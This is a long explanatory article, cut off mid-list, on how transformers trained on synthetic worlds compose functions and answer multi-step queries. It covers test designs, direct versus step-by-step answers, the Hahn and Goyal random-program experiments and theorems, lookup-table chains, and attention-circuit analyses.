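# Function composition and multi-step queries in language models trained on synthetic worlds

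## What composing functions means and how a synthetic world tests it

Function composition means applying one function and then applying a second function to the result. If f gives a person's mother and g gives a person's employer, then g(f(x)) is the employer of x's mother. People often ask language models questions of this form, and a model can produce the right answer in several ways. It may look up the mother and then look up her employer. Alternatively, the whole question and its answer may have appeared in its training text, or the model may have learned a pattern that happens to give the right name without either lookup.

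Researchers try to tell these cases apart by building small artificial worlds. Each world is a finite set of objects with functions or relations on them, usually chosen at random. A program generates all the training text from the world, so the researchers know which facts and questions the model has been trained on and can choose which to leave out.

### A world of four objects

This example world has four objects, a, b, c and d, and two functions, f and g. The first three columns below define the world completely, and the last two follow from them.

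| x | f(x) | g(x) | g(f(x)) | f(g(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | c | b |
| b | d | c | b | a |
| c | a | d | a | c |
| d | c | b | d | d |

An entry such as f(a) = b is a single-step fact, which many papers call an "atomic fact". This world has eight of them. The expression g(f(a)) is a composed query with two steps. The inner step gives f(a) = b and the outer step gives g(b) = c, so the answer is c. The object in the middle, b, is the bridge entity. Order matters for a, since f(g(a)) = f(a) = b, but not for d, because both orders send d to d. A query about d therefore can't show whether a model ignores the order of the functions.

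Statements about the same world can be true or false. A propositional statement joins claims about named objects with words like "and", "or" and "not". For instance, "f(a) = b and g(b) = d" is false because g(b) is c, even though f(a) is b. A quantified statement is about all objects or some unnamed object. "No x has f(x) = g(x)" is true, and checking it means comparing f(x) with g(x) for all four objects: b with a, d with c, a with d, and c with b. Composition also involves an implicit quantifier, because g(f(a)) = c means there is some y with f(a) = y and g(y) = c.

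### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all of these experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a synthetic world, each object and each function usually has its own token. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the actual next token. For the line "f a b", this means raising the probability of b after "f a", without any label marking f as a function.

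Experimenters usually take a model's most probable token as its answer. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as memorised if the correct object is the model's most probable token.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the position holding a can receive the information that f comes before it. The feed-forward part then transforms the information at each position. One run from the bottom layer to the top is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To produce a longer output, the model adds that token to the text and runs again.

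A model can answer g(f(a)) in two ways, where f(a) = b and g(b) = c. In a direct answer, it must output c without first writing b. In a step-by-step answer (chain of thought), it writes b and then c. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, explain why the direct format should be harder. Within one forward pass, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones, so the layer that applies g has to sit above the layer that applies f. For f(g(a)), the order is reversed, so a model that handles both may need copies of f and g at several depths. The step-by-step format avoids this problem because once the model has written b, it starts again from the bottom layer and only has to look up g(b) = c.

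### Why composing is cheaper than memorising

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, used a world of 30 objects and 10 functions. That makes 30 × 10 = 300 single-step facts. A two-step query picks an object, a first function and a second function, so there are 30 × 10 × 10 = 3,000 of them, and 30,000 with three steps. In general N objects and R functions give N·R facts and N·R^k queries of k steps. A model that reuses one table of facts needs 300 entries at any depth. A model that memorises answers needs ten times as many entries for each further step. (The count is slightly generous. One of the ten functions is the identity, which returns its input unchanged, so 570 of the 3,000 queries involve at most one real step.)

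*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) expresses the argument in bits. Naming one object out of N takes log₂N bits, about 4.9 for 30 objects, so storing the 300 facts takes roughly 1,470 bits and memorising the 3,000 answers takes roughly 14,700. But a model that answers directly cannot go back to an earlier layer to look up the second fact, so it probably has to store every fact twice, in a lower layer for first steps and in a higher one for second steps. Storing the facts then takes about 2,940 bits, which is five times less than memorising the answers rather than ten times less. In the four-object world this advantage disappears, because two copies of eight facts make 16 entries and there are only 16 two-step queries to memorise.

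There is some evidence that trained models make these savings. Johnston and colleagues trained transformers of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations to other people, and estimated how much information the models held. The estimates for direct answers fitted the two-copy account best, while those for step-by-step answers fitted the single-copy account. This evidence is only suggestive, because the inference assumes a capacity of two bits per parameter and their own models reached only about 1.6 on single-step facts. Basareh and colleagues built a world in which the third relation always equals the first followed by the second. Models could memorise it with narrower layers than they needed for a world of the same size with three unrelated relations. The gap was consistent from 360 facts upwards, but it vanished when the researchers tuned only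 the learning rate and the batch size.

None of this forces a model to compose. At two bits per parameter, all 3,000 two-step answers would fit into some 7,400 parameters, and Hahn and Goyal's smallest model had 14 million. Training also doesn't always find the solution that needs less capacity. When Johnston and colleagues cut the number of relations from 17 to 4 and kept ten two-step questions for every single-step one, some small models memorised the two-step answers individually, although composing would have needed about half the capacity. This is probably because learning each two-step answer lowered the training loss quickly, and the models then had no capacity left for the single-step facts. So the counting argument gives a reason to expect composition, but only testing a model on queries that weren't in its training data can show whether it happened.

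### From weak tests to strong ones

Tests of this kind go back to two artificial languages. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, in which recurrent networks (an older design) translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The best network for each test got 99.8% right on a random selection of new commands, 20.8% on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, and 1.2% on combinations with "jump" after training on that word alone. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) introduced PCFG SET, which nests string operations such as "reverse" and "repeat". A transformer scored 92% overall, 72% on pairs of functions that were never adjacent in training, and 50% on longer sequences. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) later raised the last two figures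 to 83% and 63% by changing the transformer's design, but accuracy on SCAN's "jump" test stayed near zero.

What a test shows depends on what the researchers withhold from training. The weakest test gives the model a new input to a combination of functions it has already practised. In many worlds the input is a string, and the functions act on each of its letters. A model that has practised "f, then g" on many strings might meet the string "a d" for the first time, with "c d" as the right output. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found 90 to 100% accuracy on checks like this before their main tests in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Success rules out memorised strings, but the model may still have learned the combination as a single merged table, "a to c, b to b, c to a, d to d", as if it were a third function with no bridge entity.

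A held-out combination prevents the model from learning the merged table, because the training text includes f(f(x)), g(g(x)) and f(g(x)) but not g(f(x)) for any x. Some experiments withhold only one chain of facts, such as g(f(a)), and keep g(f(b)), g(f(c)) and g(f(d)). In a world this small, the model could then find the missing answer by elimination. No two objects share an output, and the other three answers are b, a and d, so g(f(a)) must be c. Even when the whole combination is held out, a model can pass because of composition equivalence, where a different, trained sequence of functions gives the same outputs. It can also fail because of poor module coverage, where a function never appeared in training in the same position or next to the same function as in the test.

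The next level tests queries that use an isolated fact, one that the model learns on its own but that no composed query in training uses. Isolating f(a) = b in the four-object world means removing four of the 16 two-step queries from training: f(f(a)) and g(f(a)), which use the fact as their first step, and f(f(c)) and f(g(a)), which use it as their second. The other single-step facts are composed facts, meaning that they are used in composed queries during training.

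Johnston and colleagues worked out how three kinds of model should handle withheld two-step questions. A model with a memorised table fails on all of them. A model with two copies of the facts can answer a withheld question if each half has appeared in the right position in some other question, but it fails on isolated facts because they are missing from the copy it needs. A model with one shared table answers every question. They then built seven held-out sets, each removing one kind of item from the two-step questions: certain first people, first relations, bridge people, final attributes, first-step facts, second-step facts or complete questions. Models that answered directly generalised only to the withheld complete questions, as the two-copy account predicts. Results for models that answered step by step varied from run to run.

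Passing the isolated-fact test is strong evidence that a model can use a fact wherever it is needed. Failing it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may still compose well with the facts in its two copies. It may also need more training, because some models generalise only long after they have fitted their training data, a delay called grokking.

Another test uses more steps than training did. After training on one and two steps, the model gets f(g(f(a))), which runs from a to b to c and back to a. Success rules out merged tables for two-step sequences and any routine that stops after two steps. Failure is hard to interpret because a direct answer may need more layers than the model has, and because the functions occupy positions where they never appeared in training. Pruthi and colleagues report that scores differ substantially between new sequences of a trained length and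 sequences of another length, and they criticise earlier work for mixing the two.

The most demanding level tests the model on a new world, with new objects and new functions. If the prompt supplies the new facts, the model cannot answer correctly by recalling an answer stored in training, so it must have learned something general about composing. But because the facts are in the prompt, this test doesn't show whether the model can compose facts from memory. Training a fresh model on a second random world is a different test, which checks whether the first result was due to chance in how the world was generated. Hahn and Goyal did this with five further worlds.

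### Basic controls

A wrong answer to g(f(a)) is little evidence that a model cannot compose functions if it also cannot answer f(a). Experimenters therefore measure single-step accuracy first. If a model gets 90% of single steps right and its errors are independent, we should expect at most about 81% accuracy on two steps. Another control tests whether learning single functions is enough to compose them. Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on single functions only, which they call "base", and it did not compose them, even in the step-by-step format.

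Scores should also be compared with chance. Blind guessing gets one query in four right in the four-object world, one in 30 in Hahn and Goyal's, and one in two on true-or-false questions. The real baseline can be higher, because a function drawn freely at random tends to send several objects to the same output. A model that always names the most common output will then beat one in 30.

Studies also differ in how they score answers. Hupkes and colleagues, Ontañón and colleagues, and Pruthi and colleagues all use exact match, which counts the whole answer as wrong if one token is wrong. Ramesh and colleagues instead average accuracy over the six output tokens. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently, would score 90% under averaging and 53% under exact match.

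Random text can also contain test items by accident. To address this, Hahn and Goyal deleted every document with a passage that could serve as a prompt for any of their test tasks, then retrained a model. This removed fewer than 0.02% of documents, and accuracies with and without them were highly correlated. Two thirds of the deleted passages that matched a composition were harmless anyway, because the answer was the same as the input.

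### Why web text does not allow the same control

Most of these checks are impossible with a model trained on web text. Its training set is largely unknown, as Pruthi and colleagues point out, so nobody can establish that a combination is new to it. For example, a single sentence in a biography may name the employer of somebody's mother. Hupkes and colleagues add that natural text makes both good and bad scores ambiguous. A good score may come from memory or from rough rules that happen to work, and a bad one may mean only that little in the text required the model to learn composition. A model may also fail because the prompt did not make clear which functions to apply.

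Synthetic worlds give researchers more control but are less realistic. Hahn and Goyal's documents, for example, have no common grammar and no function words, and each repeats much more of its structure than ordinary prose does. A result from such a world shows what a transformer can learn from that kind of text, but it doesn't establish whether a commercial chatbot does the same.

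## Random function worlds with propositional and quantified tasks

Hahn and Goyal's 2023 experiments are early work on in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. Given "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Kenya", a model may continue with "Nairobi", although the prompt doesn't name the task. Hahn and Goyal argued that models can acquire this ability from ordinary text because such text reuses the same operations in new combinations. To test this, they needed text in which they knew every operation, so they generated it from their world of 30 objects and 10 random functions.

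The model has to learn facts such as f(a) = b in training, since the prompt doesn't list them. The prompt shows only some inputs with their answers, and the model has to infer from these that f is the function to apply. So when a model fails on a composed task, it may not have recognised the two functions used in the examples, or it may have recognised them but been unable to apply one after the other.

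### Documents written by random programs

Most synthetic worlds give each function a name in the text. Here the text contains only object names, and a function shows up only as a regularity in which names follow which. A small random program writes each document. It can print an object, loop over objects, pick "some" object that stands in a given relation to another, or choose between two continuations with if-then-else. The following program, in a lightly simplified version of their language, uses f and g from the four-object world:

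```
LOOP OVER x
    PRINT x
    FOR SOME y SUCH THAT f(x) = y
        PRINT y
        IF g(y) = x THEN
            PRINT y
        ELSE
            PRINT x
```

If the loop visits c, a, d and b in that order, the program writes this document:

```
c a c a b a d c c b d d
```

Each group of three starts with x and f(x). The third token is f(x) again if g(f(x)) = x, which is true for d and b, and otherwise it is x. To predict the final "d d" after b, a model has to identify the groups, though nothing in the text marks where they begin, and use the facts that f(b) = d and g(d) = b.

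The programs that Hahn and Goyal sampled loop over ten randomly chosen objects and are messier. One printed example contains an if-then-else whose branches both print the same object, and its document begins "20 1 1 1 14 25 25 25". They generated 500 million tokens per world and trained models for up to 20 passes over the data. The models had two, three, six and twelve layers, with 14, 21, 42 and 85 million parameters respectively.

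For comparison, they also trained models on three other kinds of text from the same world. Function-value prompts list separated pairs x, f(x) for a single function, so they look just like the simplest test. The other two kinds come from hidden Markov models, which generate a sequence by moving at random between hidden states. Each state here is a pair such as (a, f), and the hidden Markov model outputs f(a) before moving to the next state. One data set mixes five hidden Markov models, following a design by Xie and colleagues (2022), and the other draws new transition probabilities for every document. Text of this kind repeats operations on different objects, but it cannot nest operations to any depth.

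### The test tasks

A test prompt lists solved examples and then an unsolved one. The table shows five of the tasks, with z as the answer. The propositional tasks have one, four or eight literals, which are claims of the form f(x) = z.

| Task | Input | Condition on the answer z |
|---|---|---|
| Function evaluation | x | f(x) = z |
| Inverse | x | f(z) = x |
| Missing link | x, y | (f(x) = z and g(z) = y) or (f(y) = z and g(z) = x) |
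| Composition | x | there is some a with f(x) = a and g(a) = z |
| Relation classification | x, y | z is one label if f(x) = y, and another if g(x) = y |

In the missing link task, a two-step chain connects x and y in one direction or the other, and the model has to name the object in the middle. Suppose a world has these six facts: f(3) = 17, g(17) = 8, f(21) = 5, g(5) = 12, f(9) = 26 and g(26) = 14. With object 2 as the separator, a short prompt would be

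```
3 8 17 2 12 21 5 2 9 14
```

and the answer is 26. In the group "12 21 5" the chain runs backwards, from 21 through 5 to 12. The separator is an ordinary object, and so are the labels in classification tasks, so the model has to work out the format of the prompt as well as the task. The researchers left out inputs with more than one right answer. In the four-object world they would have had to drop the pair a, c, because f and g lead from a through b to c and also from c through a back to a.

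Composition uses the same facts, but its condition refers to a bridge entity a that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The prompt is "3 8 2 21 12 2 9" and the answer is 14. This task is the quantified counterpart of the missing link. Another quantified task extends the missing link to a chain of three functions with two objects in between, and the answer is only one of those objects. The classification tasks include distinguishing f(x) = y from f(y) = x, which requires recognising the direction of a relation.

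### What an ideal learner could do

Hahn and Goyal also proved two theorems about when this kind of learning is possible. The theorems concern an idealised learner that has the exact probability of every document. It predicts the next token from how often each continuation follows the current text across all possible documents. It has unlimited data and capacity, and no layers.

The description length D of a task is the number of nodes in the program tree that expresses it. Function evaluation takes three nodes, the missing link takes nine, and tasks with eight literals take up to 21. The iteration complexity Rₙ is roughly the number of extra nodes needed to repeat an operation on n different objects. A language with a loop command can do this with one extra node.

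Theorem 1 concerns a prompt that grows one example at a time up to n examples. Averaged over the choice of objects, the learner's total number of errors along the way is at most of the order

Rₙ + D.

The proof compares two ways a prompt such as "3 17 2 21 5 2 9 26" could arise, as a random string or as the output of a loop that prints x, f(x) and a separator. Short programs are fairly probable, since a program with D nodes has a probability of at least e^(−ρD) for some constant ρ. The learner must therefore give the whole prompt a reasonable probability, which limits its total log loss on the answers to about ρ(Rₙ + D) plus a constant. When it gets an answer wrong, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least log 2 to the loss. The limit on total loss therefore also limits the number of errors.

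If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls to zero as the prompt gets longer. With an ordinary context-free grammar, Rₙ is infinite for n above 1, because it cannot repeat an arbitrary operation on new objects. In the experiments, Rₙ was 1 for up to ten objects, although the longest test prompts had 14 examples. The bound depends on the number of functions but not on the number of objects. Each additional function makes every program that uses a particular function less probable.

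Theorem 2 covers composition with the intermediate result written out, as in "3 17 8 2 21 5 12 2 9", where the model must continue with f(9) = 26 and then g(26) = 14. The errors on each written step are at most of the order Rₙ + D for that step's function alone. While the learner predicts f(9), it can treat the third column as noise, and once it has written 26, it can ignore the 9. The guarantee is an average over all possible choices of the other function, so it need not hold for every pair of functions. It also does not apply if the intermediate result comes after the answer, because the learner must then produce g(f(9)) in a single step.

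A later theoretical paper, *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference* (2024), reaches a similar conclusion for transformers trained on a stylised task. In that task, learning from plain input-output examples requires the examples to be accurate overall, while learning from step-by-step examples doesn't.

### Which training text supported which tasks

The largest model learned none of the tasks from the mixture of five hidden Markov models. It learned only function evaluation from function-value prompts, even though every training document was a perfect example of learning from a prompt. When each document had a new hopping rule, the model scored above chance on propositional tasks but not on composed or binary ones. It scored above chance on every group only when trained on the random programs. With that training, it was nearly perfect on function evaluation and other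 tasks with few literals, and weakest on binary tasks and those with many literals.

The other patterns mostly agreed with Theorem 1. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and tasks with more literals tended to need longer prompts. Raising the number of functions from 10 to 20 or 30 made the tasks harder, but raising the number of objects from 30 to 100 or 300 did not. More objects helped on propositional tasks, where the models learned those with eight literals almost perfectly.

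This improvement probably comes from fewer coincidental matches between functions. If f(x) = y in a world of 30 objects and 10 functions, the chance that at least one other function also sends x to y is about a quarter. With 300 objects it is about 3%, so each example makes it much clearer which function is in use. The improvement is also good evidence against the models having merely memorised input-output tables, since ten times as many objects would have made that harder.

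Larger models gained most on tasks with many literals. Accuracy also tended to stay at chance for a while and then rise sharply, although the training loss fell smoothly throughout.

The models' accuracy is unlikely to come from seeing these prompts in training, since it changed little after retraining without the few documents that contained one. In a sample of 1,000 deleted documents, Hahn and Goyal found that 71% matched direct composition, mostly by chance, and 27% matched function evaluation or its inverse. Only 1.5% matched composition with the intermediate object written out, and none matched the missing link or any binary task.

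Removing either loops or "for some" from the programming language was far more damaging, and the 21-million-parameter model then learned none of the tasks from examples. Without if-then-else, it did about as well as before, even on tasks like the missing link, whose definition contains an "or".

### Two functions that never shared a program

Before generating any text, Hahn and Goyal picked two functions and made sure that no program used both, so tests that need this pair use a held-out combination. The models performed well on the propositional tasks, and accuracy dropped significantly only on some tasks with eight literals.

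Direct composition, by contrast, was hard even for pairs of functions that had appeared in the same programs, and the largest model still failed on the held-out pair. When the examples in the prompt showed the intermediate object before the answer, even the smallest model succeeded with short prompts. Showing the intermediate object after the answer helped less, and only for the larger models. Step-by-step answers also worked for chains of three and four functions, which were too difficult for every model to answer directly.

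Description length doesn't explain this. By the same count, composition takes five nodes and the missing link takes nine, so the ideal learner should find composition easier. The order of the lookups is a more likely explanation. In the missing link task, both ends of the chain are visible, so a model can find the object that f maps x to and the objects that g maps to y at the same time, then pick the one that fits both. In direct composition, the lookup in g can't start until the lookup in f has finished. The theorems don't account for this difference because their learner has no layers. Theorem 2 correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but a drop from five nodes to three only weakly explains why a task goes from impossible to easy.

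The same models can combine the same two functions, which never appeared together in training, on some tasks but not on others. They can do this when the bridge entity appears in the prompt or the answer.

Later work on pretrained models found the same weakness in a milder form. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models ten examples of a composed task, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. They counted how often a model got both steps right separately but the composition wrong. For Meta's Llama 3 family, this rate fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which doesn't. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026)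 reports a failure closer to Hahn and Goyal's, with near-perfect accuracy on single steps but chance-level accuracy on composition at every model size.

Some models do compose directly, though. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Google's Gemma-2-27B on prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", where the model must go from a city to the capital of its country. The model reached high accuracy with 20 examples, even though the prompt didn't name any countries. The researchers then used activation patching, inserting the output of two attention heads from a prompt about universities and telephone codes into a prompt about cities and capitals. More than 40% of the time, the model's top answer became the capital of the country from the university prompt. This is strong evidence that those heads carry the country in a form that later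 layers can turn into a capital or a code. The 2-billion-parameter version was much less accurate and had only a weak form of the same mechanism.

A model doesn't always reach a correct answer by first working out the intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick read each layer's internal state as if it were the model's output. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, even for correct answers. The model may have learned some link between films and years from web text, the kind of shortcut that a random world is meant to exclude.

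### When written steps and simpler examples do not help

The success of written steps in Hahn and Goyal's tests depended on the prompt. Every example showed the same two steps in the same order, so the model only had to continue the pattern. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, made the prompt less helpful by shuffling examples of a composed task together with examples of its two parts. An asterisk might mean "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign "swap the words", so that "\* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor".

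Adding examples of the composed task improved performance, but adding examples of the single skills usually reduced it. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often matched the query to one of the simple tasks and carried out only that task. Adding intermediate results to the composed examples did not reliably fix this, because a model could still match a skill to the wrong step. Performance improved when the researchers rewrote each simple example as a composed one, with a special symbol marking the missing step.

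The order of the examples may matter a lot. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025), models that received examples of the subtasks first could perform the composed task without any example of it. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with shuffled prompts, although the two studies also differ in their models and tasks. Hahn and Goyal's result on written steps is therefore best read as being about following a demonstrated sequence, since their models never had to determine which steps a problem needs.

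### What the attention heads do

Hahn and Goyal examined attention in the 21-million-parameter model, which has three layers with two attention heads each. The heads in the lower layers mostly attend to the last few tokens. One head in the top layer attends to earlier tokens printed by the same line of the program as the token the model is about to predict. In a step-by-step prompt, for example, it attends to the earlier places where an intermediate result appeared. The pattern held across 300 random training documents.

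They tested this by letting the top-layer heads attend only to corresponding positions. If these heads normally find those positions, the restriction gives the model document structure it would otherwise have to infer. Predictions improved, as did accuracy on step-by-step composition with short prompts. Similar restrictions in lower layers made predictions worse.

They also trained a simple classifier to read from the model's internal states which functions connect the most recent tokens, and it worked best on the second layer. Together these results suggest that the lower layers work out how nearby tokens are related, and the top layer then collects what happened at corresponding points earlier and applies the same function again. This explains why written steps are so easy. Once the model has written 26 and recognised the pattern, finding g(26) is no different from function evaluation.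 But this procedure doesn't let the model apply g to an object it hasn't written.

The abrupt jumps in accuracy also look less abrupt when the model's internals are examined. On step-by-step composition, a regular attention pattern appeared after about 64 million tokens of training, but accuracy rose sharply only between 128 and 256 million. Yang, Guo and colleagues found a similar delay in real language models in *From Copying to Composition* (2026). Their prompts define endings for made-up words and ask for a combination that no example shows. If "-or" means big and "-nak" means many, then many big wugs are "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the nearest example, in which a single big zud is called "zud-or-um", will answer "wug-or-um".

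They followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its training. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested meaning began to influence the answer more than the nearest example did. Accuracy did not pass chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could not write the right form without a list of options until about 3.6 trillion. By then it had long been able to do each part separately. But this task joins two endings rather than feeding the result of one lookup into another, so it is closer to the missing link than to direct composition.

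### How far the documents resemble language

Hahn and Goyal based their grammar on linguistic theory, and loops have counterparts in English. Lists repeat an operation on several objects, and so do sentences such as "Ana ordered tea, Ben coffee and Cem juice", where the verb appears only once. Hahn and Goyal also show that adding other text to the training distribution changes only the constants in Theorem 1, so an ideal learner could still learn from real text that contains much besides loops.

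Evidence from real text supports the role of repetition. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searched web text for pairs of phrases with a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". The researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. Accuracy on tasks learned from examples fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they corrupted the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The drop probably overstates how much models depend on these pairs, because the corrupted text also teaches a model that patterns break off. The test tasks were simple, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, so the result supports Hahn and Goyal's account of learning from examples more than their account of composition.

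The biggest difference from language is still that the documents share no grammar and each repeats its own format. A model trained on them constantly practices working out unfamiliar formats but never practices using a stable vocabulary. It probably picks up the ability to learn from examples more easily than it would if trained on prose.

Hahn and Goyal tested whether the pattern carried over to a commercial model by giving OpenAI's text-davinci-003 similar tasks on random ten-letter strings, with operations such as reversing the string. There are more than 10¹⁴ such strings, so almost none of them can have been in its training data. As with the small models, tasks with fewer literals needed fewer examples, direct composition was difficult, and writing the intermediate string before the answer helped more than writing it afterwards. text-davinci-003 did better than the small models on binary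 tasks. The test used only about 14 prompts for each combination of task and prompt length.

Whether practice on random programs would improve a model at other tasks is a separate question. If the document-writing language could express any computation, the ideal learner would be Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts by weighing all possible programs and favouring short ones. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) builds on this connection by training models on the output of random computations, in the hope that the structure they learn will be useful for real data.

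Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of the training text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations of them. After 50 million tokens the model had almost stopped copying the nearest example, and by the end of training it wrote the right form nearly every time. In a separate experiment with a 360-million-parameter model, such documents worked just as well when every combination they asked for had already appeared on another word. Documents of this kind also brought five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to near-perfect scores on this test. None of the five improved reliably on other composition tasks, and two got worse at a version of SCAN with the examples in the prompt.

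## Chains of lookup tables: answering directly or step by step

Hahn and Goyal's models might have given wrong answers because they failed to identify the functions from the examples. Ramesh and colleagues ruled this out in their 2023 experiments by naming the functions. Each text starts with the function names, in the order the model should apply them, followed by a string of six tokens from a set of ten. Most of the functions are random one-to-one lookup tables, which the model applies to each token separately.

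The functions f and g of the four-object world are also one-to-one, so they can serve as an example. This is how "apply f, then g, to a d b" looks in the two formats, with bars added to make it readable:

```
step by step:   f g | a d b | b c d | c d b
direct:         f g | a d b | c d b
```

A model trained on the direct format never sees the middle string "b c d".

### Five slots and 3,125 sequences

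In the main experiment, every text names five functions, one per slot. Each slot has its own four lookup tables and can also hold the identity, for a total of 21 functions. With five options in each of five slots, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. Ramesh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on 100,000 texts that used only some of these sequences, then tested the models on all of them.

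In the step-by-step format, training on 30 to 100 random sequences was enough for almost perfect accuracy on all 3,125. About 30 is probably enough because that many sequences will usually include every lookup table. Each random sequence has a one in five chance of containing any particular table, so the chance that at least one of the 20 tables is missing from 30 sequences is only about 2.5%. With ten sequences, about two tables would be missing on average.

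A second version used the same four lookup tables in every slot. It also has 3,125 sequences, but only 1,365 (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024) are different once the identities are dropped. Many "new" sequences are therefore equivalent to others, possibly to trained ones. The first version is a better test because such coincidences should be very rare there.

The choice of training sequences mattered more than their number. The "base" set of single functions was not enough, but with ten longer sequences added, the models handled nearly all 3,125 sequences. When Ramesh and colleagues instead fixed the number of real functions in each training sequence, the models generalised to most sequences only if that number was at least three. A model trained on 50 random sequences did poorly on sequences with few real functions, probably because it had hardly seen any; only 21 of the 3,125 have fewer than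 two.

Models trained only on functions in their usual slots also did not generalise to sequences with functions in other slots. Allowing any function in any slot gives 21⁵ = 4,084,101 sequences. Including 100 sequences with displaced functions in the training data helped, but accuracy still fell as more functions were out of place, and no model mastered the full set.

LSTMs, recurrent networks that keep what they have read in a fixed-size memory, did much worse. After training on 50 sequences in the step-by-step format, several got at least 99% of the tokens right on those sequences, but the best got only 28.8% on new ones, where guessing gets 10%. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which lets a transformer look back at the function it needs next.

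### Where direct answers failed

The direct format gave very different results. The table also includes a second kind of function, which rearranges the six tokens without changing them.

| Functions in a sequence | Format | Sequences in training | Accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lookup tables | Step by step | 30–100 of 3,125 | Almost perfect |
| Five lookup tables | Direct | 2,000 of 3,125 | Failed |
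| Two lookup tables | Direct | 500 of 625 | Failed |
| One lookup table, one rearrangement | Direct | 250 of 625 | Succeeded |

The last row is a weaker case of direct composition than the others, because a lookup table and a rearrangement give the same result in either order. For example, applying f to "a d b" and then reversing the string gives "d c b", and so does reversing it first and then applying f. Neither operation needs the other's output, so the model doesn't need an intermediate result. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this format works here because one function acts on the identity of the tokens and the other on their positions. Pruthi and colleagues later re-examined such contrasts in terms of composition equivalence and module coverage.

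The failures are harder to explain. Each function always had the same slot, so they can't be due to a model that answers directly needing copies of each function at several depths. The model could put the functions for slot one in its lowest layers and those for slot five near the top. Lack of practice is also an unlikely reason, since each function appeared in about 400 of the 2,000 training sequences.

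Ramesh and colleagues think the problem lies in training. The model is given only the final output, so it has to learn the individual functions from their combined effect, and it may memorise the combinations instead. Memorising would have been easy, because two lookup tables applied in sequence are equivalent to one table with ten entries. The 500 training sequences therefore contain only 5,000 entries, and a model of this size has about two million parameters.

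### Why a written step helps

Once the model has written "b c d", only a single-step query remains, as in Hahn and Goyal's Theorem 2. Apart from the functions, the model only has to learn to track which function comes next and which string to apply it to.

Ramesh and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer can apply a chain of functions step by step in a simplified version of the task. Attention uses the current token's position to find the name of the function to apply and copies that name to the token. The feed-forward part then acts as a lookup table with one entry for each pair of function and token, which makes 21 × 10 = 210 entries. The same layer runs again for each step. Trained models needed at least 500 feed-forward units rather than 210.

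A one-layer model also generalised to new sequences. At each step, it attended to the current function's name and to the token that the function should change. In larger models, the accuracy of answers read out from each layer rose sharply after feed-forward parts in the last few layers, and rarely after attention. These results are consistent with attention selecting the function and the feed-forward part applying it.

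For direct answers, their construction uses one layer per function. They conjecture that the number of layers has to grow with the number of functions unless the model is extremely wide, because a single layer would have to store a separate table for every sequence of functions. By this count, a 12-layer model has more than enough layers to compose five functions directly, so its failure to learn to do so shows only that training didn't find the direct solution.

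*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar benefit on a wider set of synthetic tasks. Earlier studies had found that transformers struggle to generalise on compositional data, but in this study they generalised when the training data included written steps.

### A circuit that tracks positions

Attention patterns show which tokens a model attends to, but not whether its answer depends on them. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) tested this in *Circuit explained* by changing a small model's internal states. Their transformer has an encoder, which processes the whole prompt, and a decoder, which generates the answer. Each has two layers with eight attention heads per layer.

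The prompts define both the objects and the functions, so the model can't store them during training. A shortened example is

```
A S B | A = red | B = blue | D = pink | B S D = pink blue pink
```

The question is "A S B". The last part shows that S outputs the colour of its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". After training on 10,000 such prompts, the model got 94% of 2,000 new ones right.

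Tang and colleagues found a group of attention heads that produces the answer in three stages:

1. In the worked example, "pink" comes from D, the third symbol in "B S D". The heads label the first token of the example's output with "third".
2. In the question, B is the third symbol, so the heads label its colour, blue, with "third" as well.
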